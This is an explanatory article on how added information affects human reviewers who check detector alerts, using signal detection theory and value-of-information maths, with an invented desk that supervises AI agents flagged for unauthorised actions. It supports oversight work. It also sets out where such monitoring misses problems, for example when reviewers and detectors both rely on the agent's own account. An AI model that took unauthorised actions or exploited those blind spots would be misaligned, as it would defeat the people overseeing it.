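# When Added Information Helps People Who Monitor Automated Systems

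## What a human monitor does and when a decision counts as better

A human monitor oversees an automated process and decides what to do when something looks wrong. Monitors work in power plants, on flight decks, in hospitals and in the security teams of large computer networks, and people who supervise AI systems do much the same job. Few of them watch everything. A detector, which may be a simple threshold on a gauge or a trained model, screens a large stream of cases and raises an alert when a case may contain a problem. A reviewer looks at the alert and decides whether to act. Detectors and reviewers together make up a monitoring desk, and the problems they screen for are rare.

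Sorkin and Woods (1985) named the reviewer's part the "alerted-monitor role" in *Systems with Human Monitors*. The automated subsystem makes a preprogrammed decision about the state of the process. Once alerted, the person may examine the underlying data, confirm or reject that decision, and take further action.

In practice the routine is rougher. According to Stanton's *Alarm initiated activities*, engineers at control desks say they notice an alarm, accept it, and judge fairly quickly whether to ignore it, monitor it, correct it superficially or investigate. Even when an alarm seems to need investigation, they may first try to correct and cancel it to see what happens. In Stanton's example, an overheated pump sets off the same alarm whether the pump has a fault, the storage vessel is empty, the supply pipe is blocked or leaking, or someone has left a valve closed, so the operator has to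 work out the cause.

A monitor's workload varies a good deal. In September 2022, a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two employees. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2024) counted 3,712 alarms in the nearly twelve hours before the fire and concluded that they contributed to delays and errors in the operators' response. According to the investigation, as AIHA (2024) reported, people can respond to no more than ten alarms in ten minutes, but the refinery had 281 in its worst ten minutes.

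On a hospital ward, a bedside monitor is the detector and a nurse is the reviewer. Bonafide, Localio and Holmes (2017), in *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*, studied nurses in a children's hospital. Fewer than 1% of the alarms required action, and the nurses took over ten minutes on average to respond.

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's network for attacks. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) note that these centres keep their platforms current with the latest security feeds. Yang, Iyer and Wang worked with one such centre and collected 115 million alerts from 2018 to 2022. The record of successful attacks for the same period has 11 entries. The ratio is not an error rate, because one attack can set off many alerts and failed attacks deserve alerts too, but the figures give some idea of an analyst's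 daily work.

Supervising AI agents works the same way. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, by running commands, editing files or sending messages. A second model or a set of rules screens each session (one run of the agent on one task) and flags those in which the agent may have done something unauthorised. The reviewer then reads some or all of the flagged session's trace, the step-by-step record of what the agent did and the reasons it gave.

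### What a desk can add

Added information means anything the reviewer sees beyond what the decision previously rested on. A reviewer might start with only a flag and the agent's last action. The desk could send this person more cases, including some that the detector passed over, or attach a likelihood to each alert. It could also provide raw data such as the full trace and the changed files, the detector's reasons for the flag, context such as the user's request and the agent's permissions, or a summary of a long trace. The agent's permissions may be evidence that the reviewer never had, but an accurate summary contains only what is already in the trace, so it can help only if the reviewer would not have read or understood all of it.

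Sometimes a small addition looks very valuable. The refinery fire involved a drum that normally contained only fuel gas. When liquid did get in, it was typically a nonflammable solution of amine and water. That day the drum filled with naphtha, which is flammable and lighter than the solution. According to the full investigation report of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2024), one level gauge, calibrated for the heavier liquid, stuck at around 67% while a radar gauge and the sight glass showed that the drum was full. The two employees who released the liquid to the ground may have believed it was the nonflammable solution. The refinery now has an alarm that goes off when the two gauges differ by more than 10%, which strongly indicates that the drum holds hydrocarbon.

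Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, accept that any additional information helps, even if its validity is fairly low, provided that the person gives the new and old information their optimal weights. They suspect that designers often add an aid simply because they believe "any additional information will be beneficial", a belief that cases like this can encourage. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), a qualitative study of security analysts' views on their alarms, makes a milder claim, that interpretable and meaningful alarms will improve analysts' decisions. This may well be right, but the study cannot establish it because it examined only what analysts think of their alarms.

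Stanton cites a list of reasons why control room operators miss an abnormal state, drawn up by the psychologist Neville Moray in 1980. The list includes both a display that omits the relevant variable and a display with too much information, so either could explain why operators miss problems.

### An invented desk, and the terms that describe it

The following example uses an invented desk, whose figures stay the same throughout, that supervises AI agents running 10,000 sessions a day. In 100 of these sessions, the agent takes an unauthorised action. The detector flags 80 of the 100, along with 495 of the 9,900 harmless sessions, so the reviewers receive 575 alerts. Three reviewers working eight hours each have 1,440 minutes a day, or about 2.5 minutes per alert. They recognise 60% of the 80 true alerts, so they find 48 problems and miss 52. The detector did not flag 20 of the missed problems,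 and the reviewers did not recognise the other 32.

The terms used here come from signal detection theory, a framework from the 1940s and 1950s for decisions based on noisy evidence. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) point out in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* that the same measures apply to a person, a machine, or the two working together. The measures for the detector in the example are as follows.

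| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of all cases that contain a problem | 100 of 10,000, or 1% |
| Hit rate | share of true problems that the detector flags | 80 of 100, or 80% |
| False-alarm rate | share of harmless cases that the detector flags | 495 of 9,900, or 5% |
| Alert precision | share of alerts that are true | 80 of 575, or 14% |
| Sensitivity (d') | how well the detector separates problems from harmless cases | about 2.5 |

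To see where the last figure comes from, suppose that the detector gives every session a score for suspicion. Problem sessions score higher on average, but the scores vary, and the two distributions overlap. The criterion is the score above which the detector raises an alert. The hit rate is the part of the problem distribution that lies above the criterion, and the false-alarm rate is the part of the harmless distribution that lies above it. Sensitivity is the distance between the means of the two distributions, in standard deviations:

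d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes roughly 1. Any spreadsheet can compute it. Here z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so d' is about 2.5.

Moving the criterion changes both rates and leaves d' alone. If the desk lowered it until the detector caught 90 of the 100 problems, the detector would also flag about 1,130 harmless sessions instead of 495. Whether that is a good trade depends on the base rate and on what mistakes cost. Meyer and Kuchar give the standard rule. Let β be the height of the problem distribution at the criterion divided by the height of the harmless one. If correct decisions cost nothing, the best value is

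β = [(1 − base rate) / base rate] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

With a base rate of 1%, the first bracket is 99. The invented detector has a β of about 2.7, so its criterion is right for a detector acting alone only if a miss is roughly 36 times as bad as a false alarm. Sorkin and Woods showed that the best setting for a detector alone is not the best one for the detector and a human reviewer together.

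People have criteria too, and a change in criterion can easily look like a change in ability. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of two people who take a memory test on faces, half of them old and half new. One correctly calls 84% of the old faces old and wrongly calls 16% of the new ones old, while the other's figures are 98% and 50%. The first person gets 84% of the answers right and the second 74%, but both have a d' of about 2.0. They tell old faces from new equally well, but the second person is readier to answer "old". When problems are rare, the percentage of correct answers becomes nearly useless. A detector that never raised an alert would judge 99% of the sessions in the earlier example correctly, while the one that catches 80 problems judges just under 95% correctly.

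Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, report that quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion has shifted. Adding information to the display in response to such a decline would probably address the wrong problem. Stanislaw and Todorov also warn that d' is independent of the criterion only if both distributions are normal and have the same standard deviation, and they consider the assumption of equal standard deviations particularly suspect. So if a new display raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, a small rise in d' is weak evidence that reviewers have got better at telling cases apart.

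Alert precision, unlike d', depends on the base rate. If only 10 sessions a day contained an unauthorised action, the same detector would flag 8 of them and about 500 harmless sessions, and its precision would fall from 14% to under 2%. A long run of false alerts is therefore poor evidence that a detector is bad at telling the two kinds of session apart.

Precision also depends on what counts as a true alert. In a study by Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, nurse scientists checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms from intensive care and found that 88.8% were false. Of the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to warrant treatment. In the invented example, an alert is true if the session contains an unauthorised action, however minor.

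### Four outcomes that people confuse

Suppose the desk starts showing its reviewers more information, and the manager reports that it helped. The manager might mean that reviewers make better decisions about the cases they open, that the whole desk finds more problems, that decisions take less time, or that reviewers feel more confident in them. Better decisions per case and more problems found count as improvements. Faster decisions count only if the desk uses the time saved, and greater confidence alone does not count.

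Reviewers make better decisions per case when they separate true alerts from false ones more accurately. If they recognised 70% of the 80 true alerts each day instead of 60%, they would find 56 problems instead of 48. This is a gain in accuracy only if they do not also start treating many more harmless sessions as problems, because a reviewer who needs less evidence to call an alert true will also recognise more true alerts.

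The total number of problems the desk finds can change independently of how well reviewers decide on each alert. If the added information takes so long to read that other alerts stay unopened, the desk may find fewer problems even though reviewers decide better on every alert they open. The total can also rise without anyone deciding better. If the detector passed on 90 of the 100 problems, and reviewers kept up and still recognised 60% of those, they would find 54. Information shown beside an alert cannot help reviewers find the 20 problems that never produced one.

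Faster decisions are harder to judge. Wixted lists trade-offs between speed and accuracy among the influences on where people place their criterion, so a quicker reviewer may just be more careless or readier to report a problem. Suppose accuracy holds and the time per alert falls from 2.5 minutes to 2. The desk then saves almost five hours a day. If reviewers spend those hours on sessions drawn at random from the 9,425 that the detector passed over, they can read about 144. Only 20 problems are among the 9,425, so even a perfect reader would find about one every three days. A second look at doubtful alerts seems a much better use of the time, since reviewers fail to recognise 32 problems among the 575 alerts. Meyer and Kuchar similarly allow that an aid of low sensitivity may be worth having if it saves the operator effort.

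Greater confidence is the outcome most likely to mislead, because confidence does carry some information. In signal detection theory it reflects the strength of the evidence, and Wixted explains why people's high-confidence decisions are typically more accurate than their hesitant ones. But that comparison is between decisions made under the same conditions. If a new panel makes every reviewer surer of every decision, it does not follow that accuracy has risen too, since a fluent explanation could raise confidence without containing any new evidence. Meyer and Kuchar ask that an aid either raise detection performance or bring some other benefit that its designers can clearly specify, and a reviewer's feeling of certainty does not meet that requirement.

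## Calculate the most that the added information could contribute

Before a desk builds a new panel, it can calculate how much the panel would contribute if reviewers used it perfectly. Real reviewers will usually fall short of this upper limit, so the calculation is most useful when the limit is low.

### What a piece of information is worth

The value of information is how much it reduces the expected loss from a decision. Calculating it requires the possible actions, the possible states of a case, and the loss from each combination of action and state.

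The invented desk has 80 true and 495 false alerts a day. Suppose first that its reviewers see only the alert, and must either stop the session or let it run. Stopping a harmless session is a loss of 1 unit, and letting a problem through is a loss of 10. (The ratio is lower than the 36 used for the detector because a false alert only requires the desk to take a look, while a wrong stop interrupts somebody's work.) Letting every flagged session run would lose 800 units a day and stopping them all would lose 495, so the reviewers should stop them all.

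Now the desk adds a list of each agent's permissions. The list is slightly out of date, so it includes the agent's action in 8 of the 80 problem sessions and 396 of the 495 harmless ones. Of the 404 sessions with a listed action, only 8 are problems, and letting them all run loses 80 units. The other 171 sessions include 72 problems and 99 harmless sessions, so stopping them all loses 99 units. The list therefore reduces the total daily loss from 495 units to 179, a reduction of 316.

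The list has this value only because it changes what reviewers do. If a missed problem caused a loss of 50 units instead of 10, reviewers should stop the 404 sessions as well, and the list would be worth nothing. No information about these alerts could be worth more than 495 units a day, which is what the desk would gain from knowing the truth about each one.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, give the general form. Let R(V) be the expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees a signal V, knows how often each value of V goes with each state, and picks the best action for each value. Let R(∅) be the payoff from the best single action when there is no signal. Then

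value of V = R(V) − R(∅)

This value is never negative. An ideal decision-maker can always ignore the information and do what she would have done anyway, so whatever the result turns out to be, her best action is at least as good as the one she had in mind. In symbols, if U(a | e) is the expected payoff of action a after result e, and P(e) is the probability of that result,

Σ P(e) · max U(a | e) ≥ max Σ P(e) · U(a | e)

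where each maximum is over the available actions. On the left she chooses after seeing the result, and on the right she chooses one action for all results. The two sides are equal only if some single action is best whatever the result. The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known version of this proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, discusses two forerunners, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

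The proof makes strong assumptions. Getting and reading the information must take no time, effort or money, looking at it must not change the case itself, and the decision-maker must give it the right weight. Even then, the result holds only on average, before she knows what the information will be, so a single reading can still lead her to a worse decision.

She must also have correct beliefs about the source, and this assumption can easily be false. Suppose that nobody maintains the permissions list, and it comes to cover the agent's action in 60 of the 80 problem sessions. Reviewers who still trust the list let all 60 run. They lose 600 units for the missed problems and 99 for wrong stops, a total of 699, whereas they would have lost 495 without the list. An ideal decision-maker would know that the list was out of date, stop every session, and lose the same 495 units as without it.

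### When one source is better whatever the costs

Suppose the desk can afford only one of two automatic checks. The first catches 60% of problems and flags 1% of harmless sessions, while the second catches 95% and flags 30%. The second is the better choice if catching more problems matters more to the desk than avoiding the additional wrong stops, and otherwise the first is better.

One source of information can be at least as useful as another for every set of actions and losses. Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman defined such a source as more informative than the other. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) proved that a source is more informative in this sense if its output can be turned into the other's by discarding detail or adding noise, without looking at the case again. He also proved the converse for problems with only two states. A desk that asks whether a session contains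 an unauthorised action has a two-state problem.

This settles some design questions without any data. To an ideal reader, a detector's graded score is at least as useful as the alert made from it, however misses and false alarms are weighted, and a full trace is at least as useful as its summary. Blackwell also showed that such an ordering still holds when a third source is added to each, provided the third source is independent of both. Most pairs of sources have no such ordering, so they have to be compared numerically.

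### The ceiling for two independent sources

Costs are often hard to agree on. Sensitivity, or d', gives a limit that does not depend on them.

Suppose that two sources each give every session a score. Among harmless sessions both scores vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Among problem sessions they vary around d₁ and d₂, with the same standard deviation. Their errors are independent. A reviewer multiplies the scores by weights w₁ and w₂ and adds them. On average, problem sessions then score higher than harmless ones by w₁d₁ + w₂d₂. Because the variances of independent errors add, the standard deviation of the sum is √(w₁² + w₂²). The sensitivity of the combination is the ratio of the two:

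d' = (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂) / √(w₁² + w₂²)

This is largest when each weight is proportional to the sensitivity of its source. Putting w₁ = d₁ and w₂ = d₂ gives

d' = √(d₁² + d₂²)

Meyer and Kuchar take this as the most that two detectors can achieve together. No other rule would do better, because under these assumptions the weighted sum keeps all the information the two scores contain about the session. With poorer weights, the sum can easily perform worse than the better detector alone.

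To use the formula, the desk needs to know its reviewers' own sensitivity. They recognise 60% of the true alerts. Suppose they also mistake 23% of the false ones, about 114 a day, for real problems. Their d' on alerts is then z(0.60) − z(0.23), or about 1.

The new source's sensitivity must be measured on the same alerts that reviewers see. The existing detector has a d' of about 2.5 over all 10,000 sessions, but it has flagged every session that reaches a reviewer, so the flag can't help the reviewer tell true alerts from false ones. A new detector that resembles the old one may also perform very well over all the sessions but be of little use on the 575 alerts.

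Many aids give only a yes or a no. An ideal reviewer responds by changing her criterion, so that she needs less evidence of her own to report a problem after a yes and more after a no. Meyer and Kuchar work through a case in which the person and the aid both have a d' of 1, problems are as common as harmless cases, and a false alarm is half as bad as a miss. The person's best criterion, measured in standard deviations from the midpoint between the two distributions, is −0.69 without the aid, −1.32 after a yes, and 0.31 after a no.

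To find the ceiling, they set the person's criteria to these best values for a given setting of the aid, computed the overall hit and false-alarm rates, and converted them into a single d'. They then varied the aid's own criterion until that d' was as high as possible. The maximum is therefore lower in practice if somebody has set the aid's threshold for another purpose. The following formula fits their results closely, where d_H is the person's sensitivity and d_A the aid's:

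d' = √(d_H² + d_A² − 0.3·d_H·d_A)

The subtracted term accounts for the information lost when a graded score is reduced to a yes or a no. The formula is an approximation. When the aid is less than 0.3 times as sensitive as the person, it gives a combined sensitivity below the person's own, which is impossible for an ideal user. Such a result is best treated as no gain.

The table applies this to reviewers with a d' of 1. Meyer and Kuchar computed the yes/no ceilings directly. The last column converts these ceilings into the number of true alerts, out of 80, that reviewers on the invented desk would recognise if they still mistook 23% of the false alerts for problems.

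| d' of the added source | Ceiling if it gives a graded score | Ceiling if it gives a yes or no | True alerts recognised with the yes/no aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| no added source | 1 | 1 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.08 | 51 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.3 | 57 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 2.06 | 73 |

An aid half as good as the reviewers could help them recognise at most three more problems a day. With an aid twice as good as they are, the reviewers could recognise 73 of the day's 80 problems, compared with 48 on their own. At the same false-alarm rate, that aid alone would recognise about 72. If the desk must keep a person in charge of the decision, it should compare 73 with 48, and the aid is clearly worth having. If it could let the aid decide, it should compare 73 with 72, because the reviewers would then add only about one problem a day.

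When two sources are combined, the squares of their sensitivities add, so a graded source half as sensitive as the other contributes a quarter as much to the sum and raises d' by only 12%, while an equally sensitive one raises it by 41%. A second source helps in the cases that the better source leaves in doubt, and a weak source seldom provides strong enough evidence to settle them. This is why Meyer and Kuchar find that combining a person and an aid improves most on the better of the two when they are about equally good.

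Some of the assumptions behind these ceilings are doubtful in practice. Meyer and Kuchar assume that events are independent over time, but a single attack on a network can produce a long run of related alerts. They also assume that an alert does not affect how well the person sees the evidence, but they cite an experiment suggesting that it might, perhaps because people look more carefully after a warning. If so, the person and the aid together could do better than the formula allows. The assumption that the person and the aid make independent errors is the most likely to inflate the ceiling.

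### What overlap does to the ceiling

Two detectors trained on the same logs will tend to make the same mistakes. So will a reviewer and a detector who both depend on the agent's own account of what it did. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of two graded sources. The best weighted sum then has

d'² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)

Two sources that each have a d' of 1 have a combined d' of 1.41 when ρ is 0, 1.15 when ρ is 0.5, and 1.03 when ρ is 0.9. On the invented desk, reviewers recognise 48 true alerts on their own at the usual false-alarm rate. At that same rate, a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the number recognised with the added information from 60 to 53.

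The desk has to measure ρ separately among known problems and among known harmless sessions. Any two good sources will agree strongly across all sessions combined just because both respond to problems, and that agreement is no reason to reject either.

When the sources are unequal, overlap can remove the benefit altogether. Rearranging the formula shows that adding a second source to the first raises d'² by

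(d₂ − ρd₁)² / (1 − ρ²)

If the reviewers have a d' of 1, the new source has a d' of 0.5, and ρ is 0.5, the increase is exactly zero. The new source is then a noisy copy of the information reviewers already have, which is Blackwell's case of a source that could be produced from another.

If ρ rises still further, the benefit returns. Suppose a detector's score tends to be high in long sessions, whether or not anything is wrong. Session length may be poor evidence of a problem by itself, but a reviewer who knows the length can discount a high score that it explains. To benefit, the reviewer has to treat a high value of the weaker source, here a long session, as a reason to be less suspicious, and people may well not do this unless told to.

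In *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, Elvers and Elrif (1997) tested the effect of overlap on people who worked with an automated alarm to watch a system for abnormal states. The person and the alarm monitored the same information, partly separate information, or entirely separate information. Elvers and Elrif also varied how readily the alarm and the person responded, and gave participants an easy or a difficult tracking task to do at the same time. The combined sensitivity of person and alarm fell as their information overlapped more, as the formula predicts. More importantly for a desk, the alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, especially when the overlap was large. Elvers and Elrif think that large overlap is probably more typical outside the laboratory. The experiment did not test this, but it seems right for desks where people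 and detectors use the same logs.

### Estimating what reviewers do not already use

Measuring the correlation between a reviewer's errors and a detector's is awkward, because reviewers rarely produce a score. Guo and colleagues get round this by using the decisions themselves. Their reasoning is that any information people use must show up sooner or later as variation in what they decide. So they treat the decisions as a signal, D, and calculate how much better an ideal decision-maker would do with D and the new source V than with D alone:

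complementary value of V = R(D and V) − R(D)

A desk can estimate this from past cases if it knows the truth about each case, what the reviewer decided, and what the new source would have shown. It trains one model to predict the truth from the reviewers' decisions alone, and another to predict it from the decisions and the source together. For each case, it finds the action that looks best on each model's prediction and calculates the loss that action would have caused. The average difference in loss between the two models is the source's complementary value. Guo and colleagues recommend testing the models on cases held out of the training data and checking that the predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, since a model that has merely memorised its cases will inflate the estimate.

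A low result means either that the source is uninformative or that reviewers already use what it contains, and the desk can leave the source out in either case. The calculation requires knowing which dismissed alerts were real problems. The invented desk's records do not identify the 32 problems that its reviewers examined and dismissed, so someone would first have to audit a sample of dismissed alerts or add seeded cases, whose answers the desk knows.

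Guo and colleagues tested the measure by asking 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then with a model's prediction. Participants saw six features of each house, but the researchers had disguised two of them, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, by labelling them "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and altering their scales. One model used all six features, and the other used only the four that people could interpret. The researchers added noise to the six-feature model's data so that the two models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. Even so, the complementary value was 4.6 percentage points of error for the six-feature model and 2.0 for the four-feature model.

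As the measure predicted, the six-feature model helped participants more. They reduced their error by 6.2 percentage points with it and by 6.0 with the other model, a far smaller difference than the calculation might lead one to expect, and the 95% intervals overlap. The gap widened, to 6.9 against 5.3, when the screen gave the usual breakdown of each prediction and also highlighted the features that gave the model information people lacked. Both models reduced error by more than their complementary value because the calculation starts from the best use anyone could make of people's first guesses, while the participants started from the guesses themselves. Because the researchers built the missing information into the task, the experiment shows that the measure can work, but not how often real sources provide information that people lack.

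Another of their analyses suggests how much of the available information people can leave unused. It draws on 5,524 people's judgements of whether videos were genuine or deepfakes (videos altered with a neural network). The full information consisted of seven features of the videos, the people's judgements and a detection model's predictions. The model's predictions alone provided about 65% of the full information's value, and unaided people's judgements provided about 15%. People who had seen the predictions reached about 30%, although they could have reached about 65% by copying them.

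The same method can identify what people are missing. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, applied it to the deepfake videos feature by feature. A flickering face had the most unused value for people and the least for the model, so pointing it out to people is an obvious thing to try. They also warn against testing features only one at a time, because two signals that are worthless separately can be decisive together. For example, a reviewer may learn little from a record that an agent deleted a folder, or from a list of the folders it was allowed to change, but with both can see whether the deletion was authorised.

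### From an ideal agent to a real operator

The calculations so far assume a reviewer who makes perfect use of everything on the screen. Horvitz and Barry (2013), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, show how to do them for a real person instead. They describe work from the early 1990s at NASA's Mission Control Center in Houston, where flight engineers watched pressures, temperatures and voltages in the Space Shuttle's propulsion systems. If something went wrong while an engine was firing, an engineer had to decide quickly whether to continue, stop, or redirect fuel to other engines. Continuing could destroy the engine or the whole vehicle, and stopping too early could force the crew to ditch in the ocean.

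The computer already had all the sensor readings, so it could show another one without collecting more data. But reading it took time, and a delay could be harmful when an engine was failing. Horvitz and Barry therefore defined several values for the same piece of information.

They call the first the expected value of revealed information. The computer finds the action that an ideal expert would choose based on the readings on the screen, and the action that the expert would choose if the screen also showed the extra reading. It then compares the two actions using all the data it has. If they are the same, the extra reading has no value. The value can be negative, because a reading that is misleading on its own may lead the expert to choose a worse action. This does not contradict Good's proof, which concerns the average over all possible readings, because the computer is evaluating one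 particular reading that is already in its data. A net version of the measure also accounts for how much worse each action becomes while the expert reads.

The expected value of displayed information replaces the ideal expert with a model of the actual operator. Instead of one best action, the calculation uses the probability that this operator will take each action after seeing a given display:

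value of displaying e = Σ P(action | display with e) × payoff − Σ P(action | display without e) × payoff

Each payoff includes the effect of the time that the operator needs to read that display.

The permissions list was worth 316 units a day to an ideal reviewer. If hurried reviewers misread it and let through a quarter of the 171 sessions in which the agent's action was not on the list, they would miss 18 more problems, and the list's value would fall to about 161 units. If they let through more than about half of those sessions, the desk would be better off without the list.

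The probabilities are hard to find. Horvitz and Barry asked people who trained flight engineers to model what a trainee believes. The trainers found it easiest to start from the expert model of the engine and delete the distinctions that trainees had not yet learned. The researchers then had to guess how beliefs turned into actions, for instance by assuming that people are more likely to take an action the better it looks to them. This took so much work that they thought the measure better suited to training systems. For live monitoring, where only experts made the decisions, they preferred the simpler measure based on an ideal expert. They report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic about the displays, which is encouraging but does not show that anyone made better decisions.

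A monitoring desk will seldom need such a model, because it can show the information to some of its reviewers and see what they do. It still makes sense to calculate the ideal value first, because this can be done from past cases before anyone designs a display.

### Decide whether to go on

With the costs used earlier, the invented desk loses about 434 units a day on its alerts. The 32 true alerts reviewers fail to recognise account for 320, and the 114 harmless sessions they stop account for the rest. If reviewers already used the best criterion for these costs, a yes/no aid with a d' of 0.5 would save them at most about 16 units a day. An aid as good as the reviewers would save about 58.

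Reviewers could save about 60 units without any new information by using a less strict criterion, because a miss at this desk counts ten times as much as a wrong stop. With the best criterion, they would recognise about 67 of the 80 true alerts instead of 48, but they would also stop about 244 harmless sessions instead of 114. If managers find that many wrong stops unacceptable, they have given wrong stops too little weight and should correct that weight before they calculate anything else.

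The uncertainty in these estimates can be larger than a small gain. If the desk knows the answers to 80 true and 495 false alerts, the 95% margin of error on the reviewers' d' is about 0.3 either way, so a ceiling of 1.08 is indistinguishable from no gain. The source may also matter a great deal in one type of case even when the average gain is small, so the calculation is worth repeating for the few types of alert where someone expects the source to help.

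A high maximum contribution is a reason to continue, but it does not predict how well reviewers will perform. In *Leaving money on the table*, 127 people tried to detect signals with and without an aid. With the aid, they consistently performed below the optimum, and they fell furthest below it when the aid was most reliable.

A low ceiling is more conclusive than a high one, because actual reviewers can't exceed it under the same assumptions. If the ceiling is low and the information is meant to improve decisions, the desk should stop here and leave the information out. A low ceiling doesn't rule out a source meant to save time, such as a summary.

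## Check whether people will weigh it correctly

Valid information can make a desk's decisions worse if reviewers give it the wrong weight. Suppose the invented desk adds a second detector that marks 60% of the true alerts and 40% of the false ones (a d' of about 0.5). Busy reviewers begin stopping every session it marks and letting the rest run. They stop 48 of the 80 problem sessions, the same number as without the detector, but they now stop 198 harmless sessions instead of 114. An ideal reviewer, who used the marks only to decide doubtful cases, could have stopped up to three more problem sessions than before without stopping any more harmless ones.

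### How far the criterion should move

The more informative an alert or a silence is, the further a reviewer should move their criterion in response. In Meyer and Kuchar's example where the person and the aid both have a d' of 1, the aid raises an alert in 79% of problem cases and 42% of harmless ones, so an alert is about 1.9 times as likely when there is a problem. The aid stays silent in 58% of harmless cases and 21% of problem cases, so silence is about 2.7 times as likely when there is no problem.

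The best criterion moves by the natural logarithm of this ratio, divided by the person's d'. From its starting point of −0.69, it falls by 0.63 to −1.32 after an alert and rises by about 1.0 to 0.31 after silence. The base rate and the costs determine the starting point but don't affect the shifts. A person with a d' of 2 should shift only half as far, because each step along her scale is stronger evidence.

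If a false alarm loses 1 unit and a miss loses 2, this person loses about 40 units per 100 cases without the aid and 34 with the best shifts. Someone who obeys the aid every time loses 42.

Meyer and Kuchar also calculated what happens when the shift is too small or too large. As the shift shrinks, performance approaches that of the person alone, and as it grows, performance approaches that of the aid alone. Which error does more damage therefore depends on whether the person or the aid performs better. The table shows the results for a reviewer with a d' of 1 when problems are as common as harmless cases and missing a problem is as bad as raising a false alarm.

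| How far the reviewer shifts | Correct with a weak aid (d' = 0.5) | Correct with a strong aid (d' = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| not at all | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| half the best shift | 70.2% | 82.3% |
| the best shift | 70.5% | 84.8% |
| twice the best shift | 69.4% | 84.2% |
| obeys the aid every time | 59.9% | 84.1% |

With the weak aid, the reviewer can gain at most 1.4 percentage points and can lose more than 9. Ignoring it does little harm, and she does slightly worse than on her own once she shifts a little more than twice as far as she should. With the strong aid, always following it is nearly as good as using it ideally. But if she shifts only half as far as she should, she is less accurate than the aid alone, so the desk would do better to use the aid without her.

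### How far people actually move it

People usually shift their criterion too little, which psychologists call "sluggish beta" after the β that describes where the criterion lies. Meyer and Kuchar list experiments going back to the 1960s, including studies of quality inspection and reading dental X-rays, in which people adjusted too little to how often problems occurred or to the consequences of mistakes.

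The same happens with aids. In a 1974 study by Ingleby, which Meyer and Kuchar summarise, people listened for a sound while a visual cue indicated when it was likely. They used different criteria with and without the cue, but the difference was clearly too small. The exception was a condition with a highly valid cue, where people seemed to pay less attention to the sound and give the cue more weight, even though the sound alone was still the better evidence. People can also give weight to an uninformative aid. In simulated production tasks, participants kept responding to a warning light that was unrelated to the state of the system.

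In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) tested both a good and a poor aid. They asked 80 students to use the length of bars in a picture to judge whether a product was faulty. Half the products were faulty. Each student judged 60 pictures alone and then, after practice, 200 with an aid that showed either "Sort out" or "Pass". One group's aid was right 90% of the time (a d' of 2.6) and the other's 70% of the time (a d' of 1.05). The students' own d' averaged 1.79. After every decision, half of each group also learned whether they had been right.

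In the next table, the total shift is the distance, in standard deviations, between a person's criterion after "Pass" and their criterion after "Sort out". The best total shift is calculated from the rule above, and the actual one is the sum of the average shifts that Wiczorek and Meyer measured.

| Aid | Feedback during the task | Best total shift | Actual total shift | d' with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
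| strong | no | 2.5 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| strong | yes | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.48 |
| weak | no | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.60 |
| weak | yes | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.61 |

Without feedback, students with the strong aid shifted a little over half as far as they should have. Their d' of 2.0 was not significantly better than their score without the aid, and was well below the 2.6 they could have reached by copying it. This is consistent with the experiment described earlier, in which 127 people fell furthest below the optimum when their aid was most reliable.

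The results with the weak aid are harder to interpret. The students did worse with it than alone, and Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that they relied too much on an aid they should have ignored. But if the aid's errors were independent of the students' own, an ideal user would have done better with it than without it, reaching a d' of about 2.0. The students' average shifts were also close to the best ones, and should have given them almost the same d' as an ideal user if they had judged the bars as well as before.

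Something else must have lowered their performance. They may have looked less carefully once they had an aid, or followed it on some pictures and ignored it on others for no good reason. They may also have been tired, since the aided pictures always came last and no comparison group continued without the aid to rule this out. So a desk that finds its reviewers shift by the right amount on average should still check their accuracy.

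It is unclear why people give aids the wrong weight. A common theory is that they follow an aid when they trust it more than they trust themselves. In this experiment, students who trusted the aid more after training relied somewhat more on its "Pass" signal (a correlation of 0.31), but their confidence in themselves did not predict their reliance. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat the aid as a teammate, so they feel they should take some of its advice and also contribute something themselves. They cite a study of human advisers in which experts accepted about 20% of novices' advice, while novices took no more than 40% of the advice they received. If they are right, a reviewer will probably give some weight to anything the desk labels as help.

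### Counting the same evidence twice

Reviewers can count the same evidence twice, a mistake economists call correlation neglect. For example, a reviewer might become suspicious when she reads in a trace that an agent deleted a folder, then more suspicious when she sees that the detector gave the session a high score. If the detector gave that score because of the deletion, she has counted the deletion twice.

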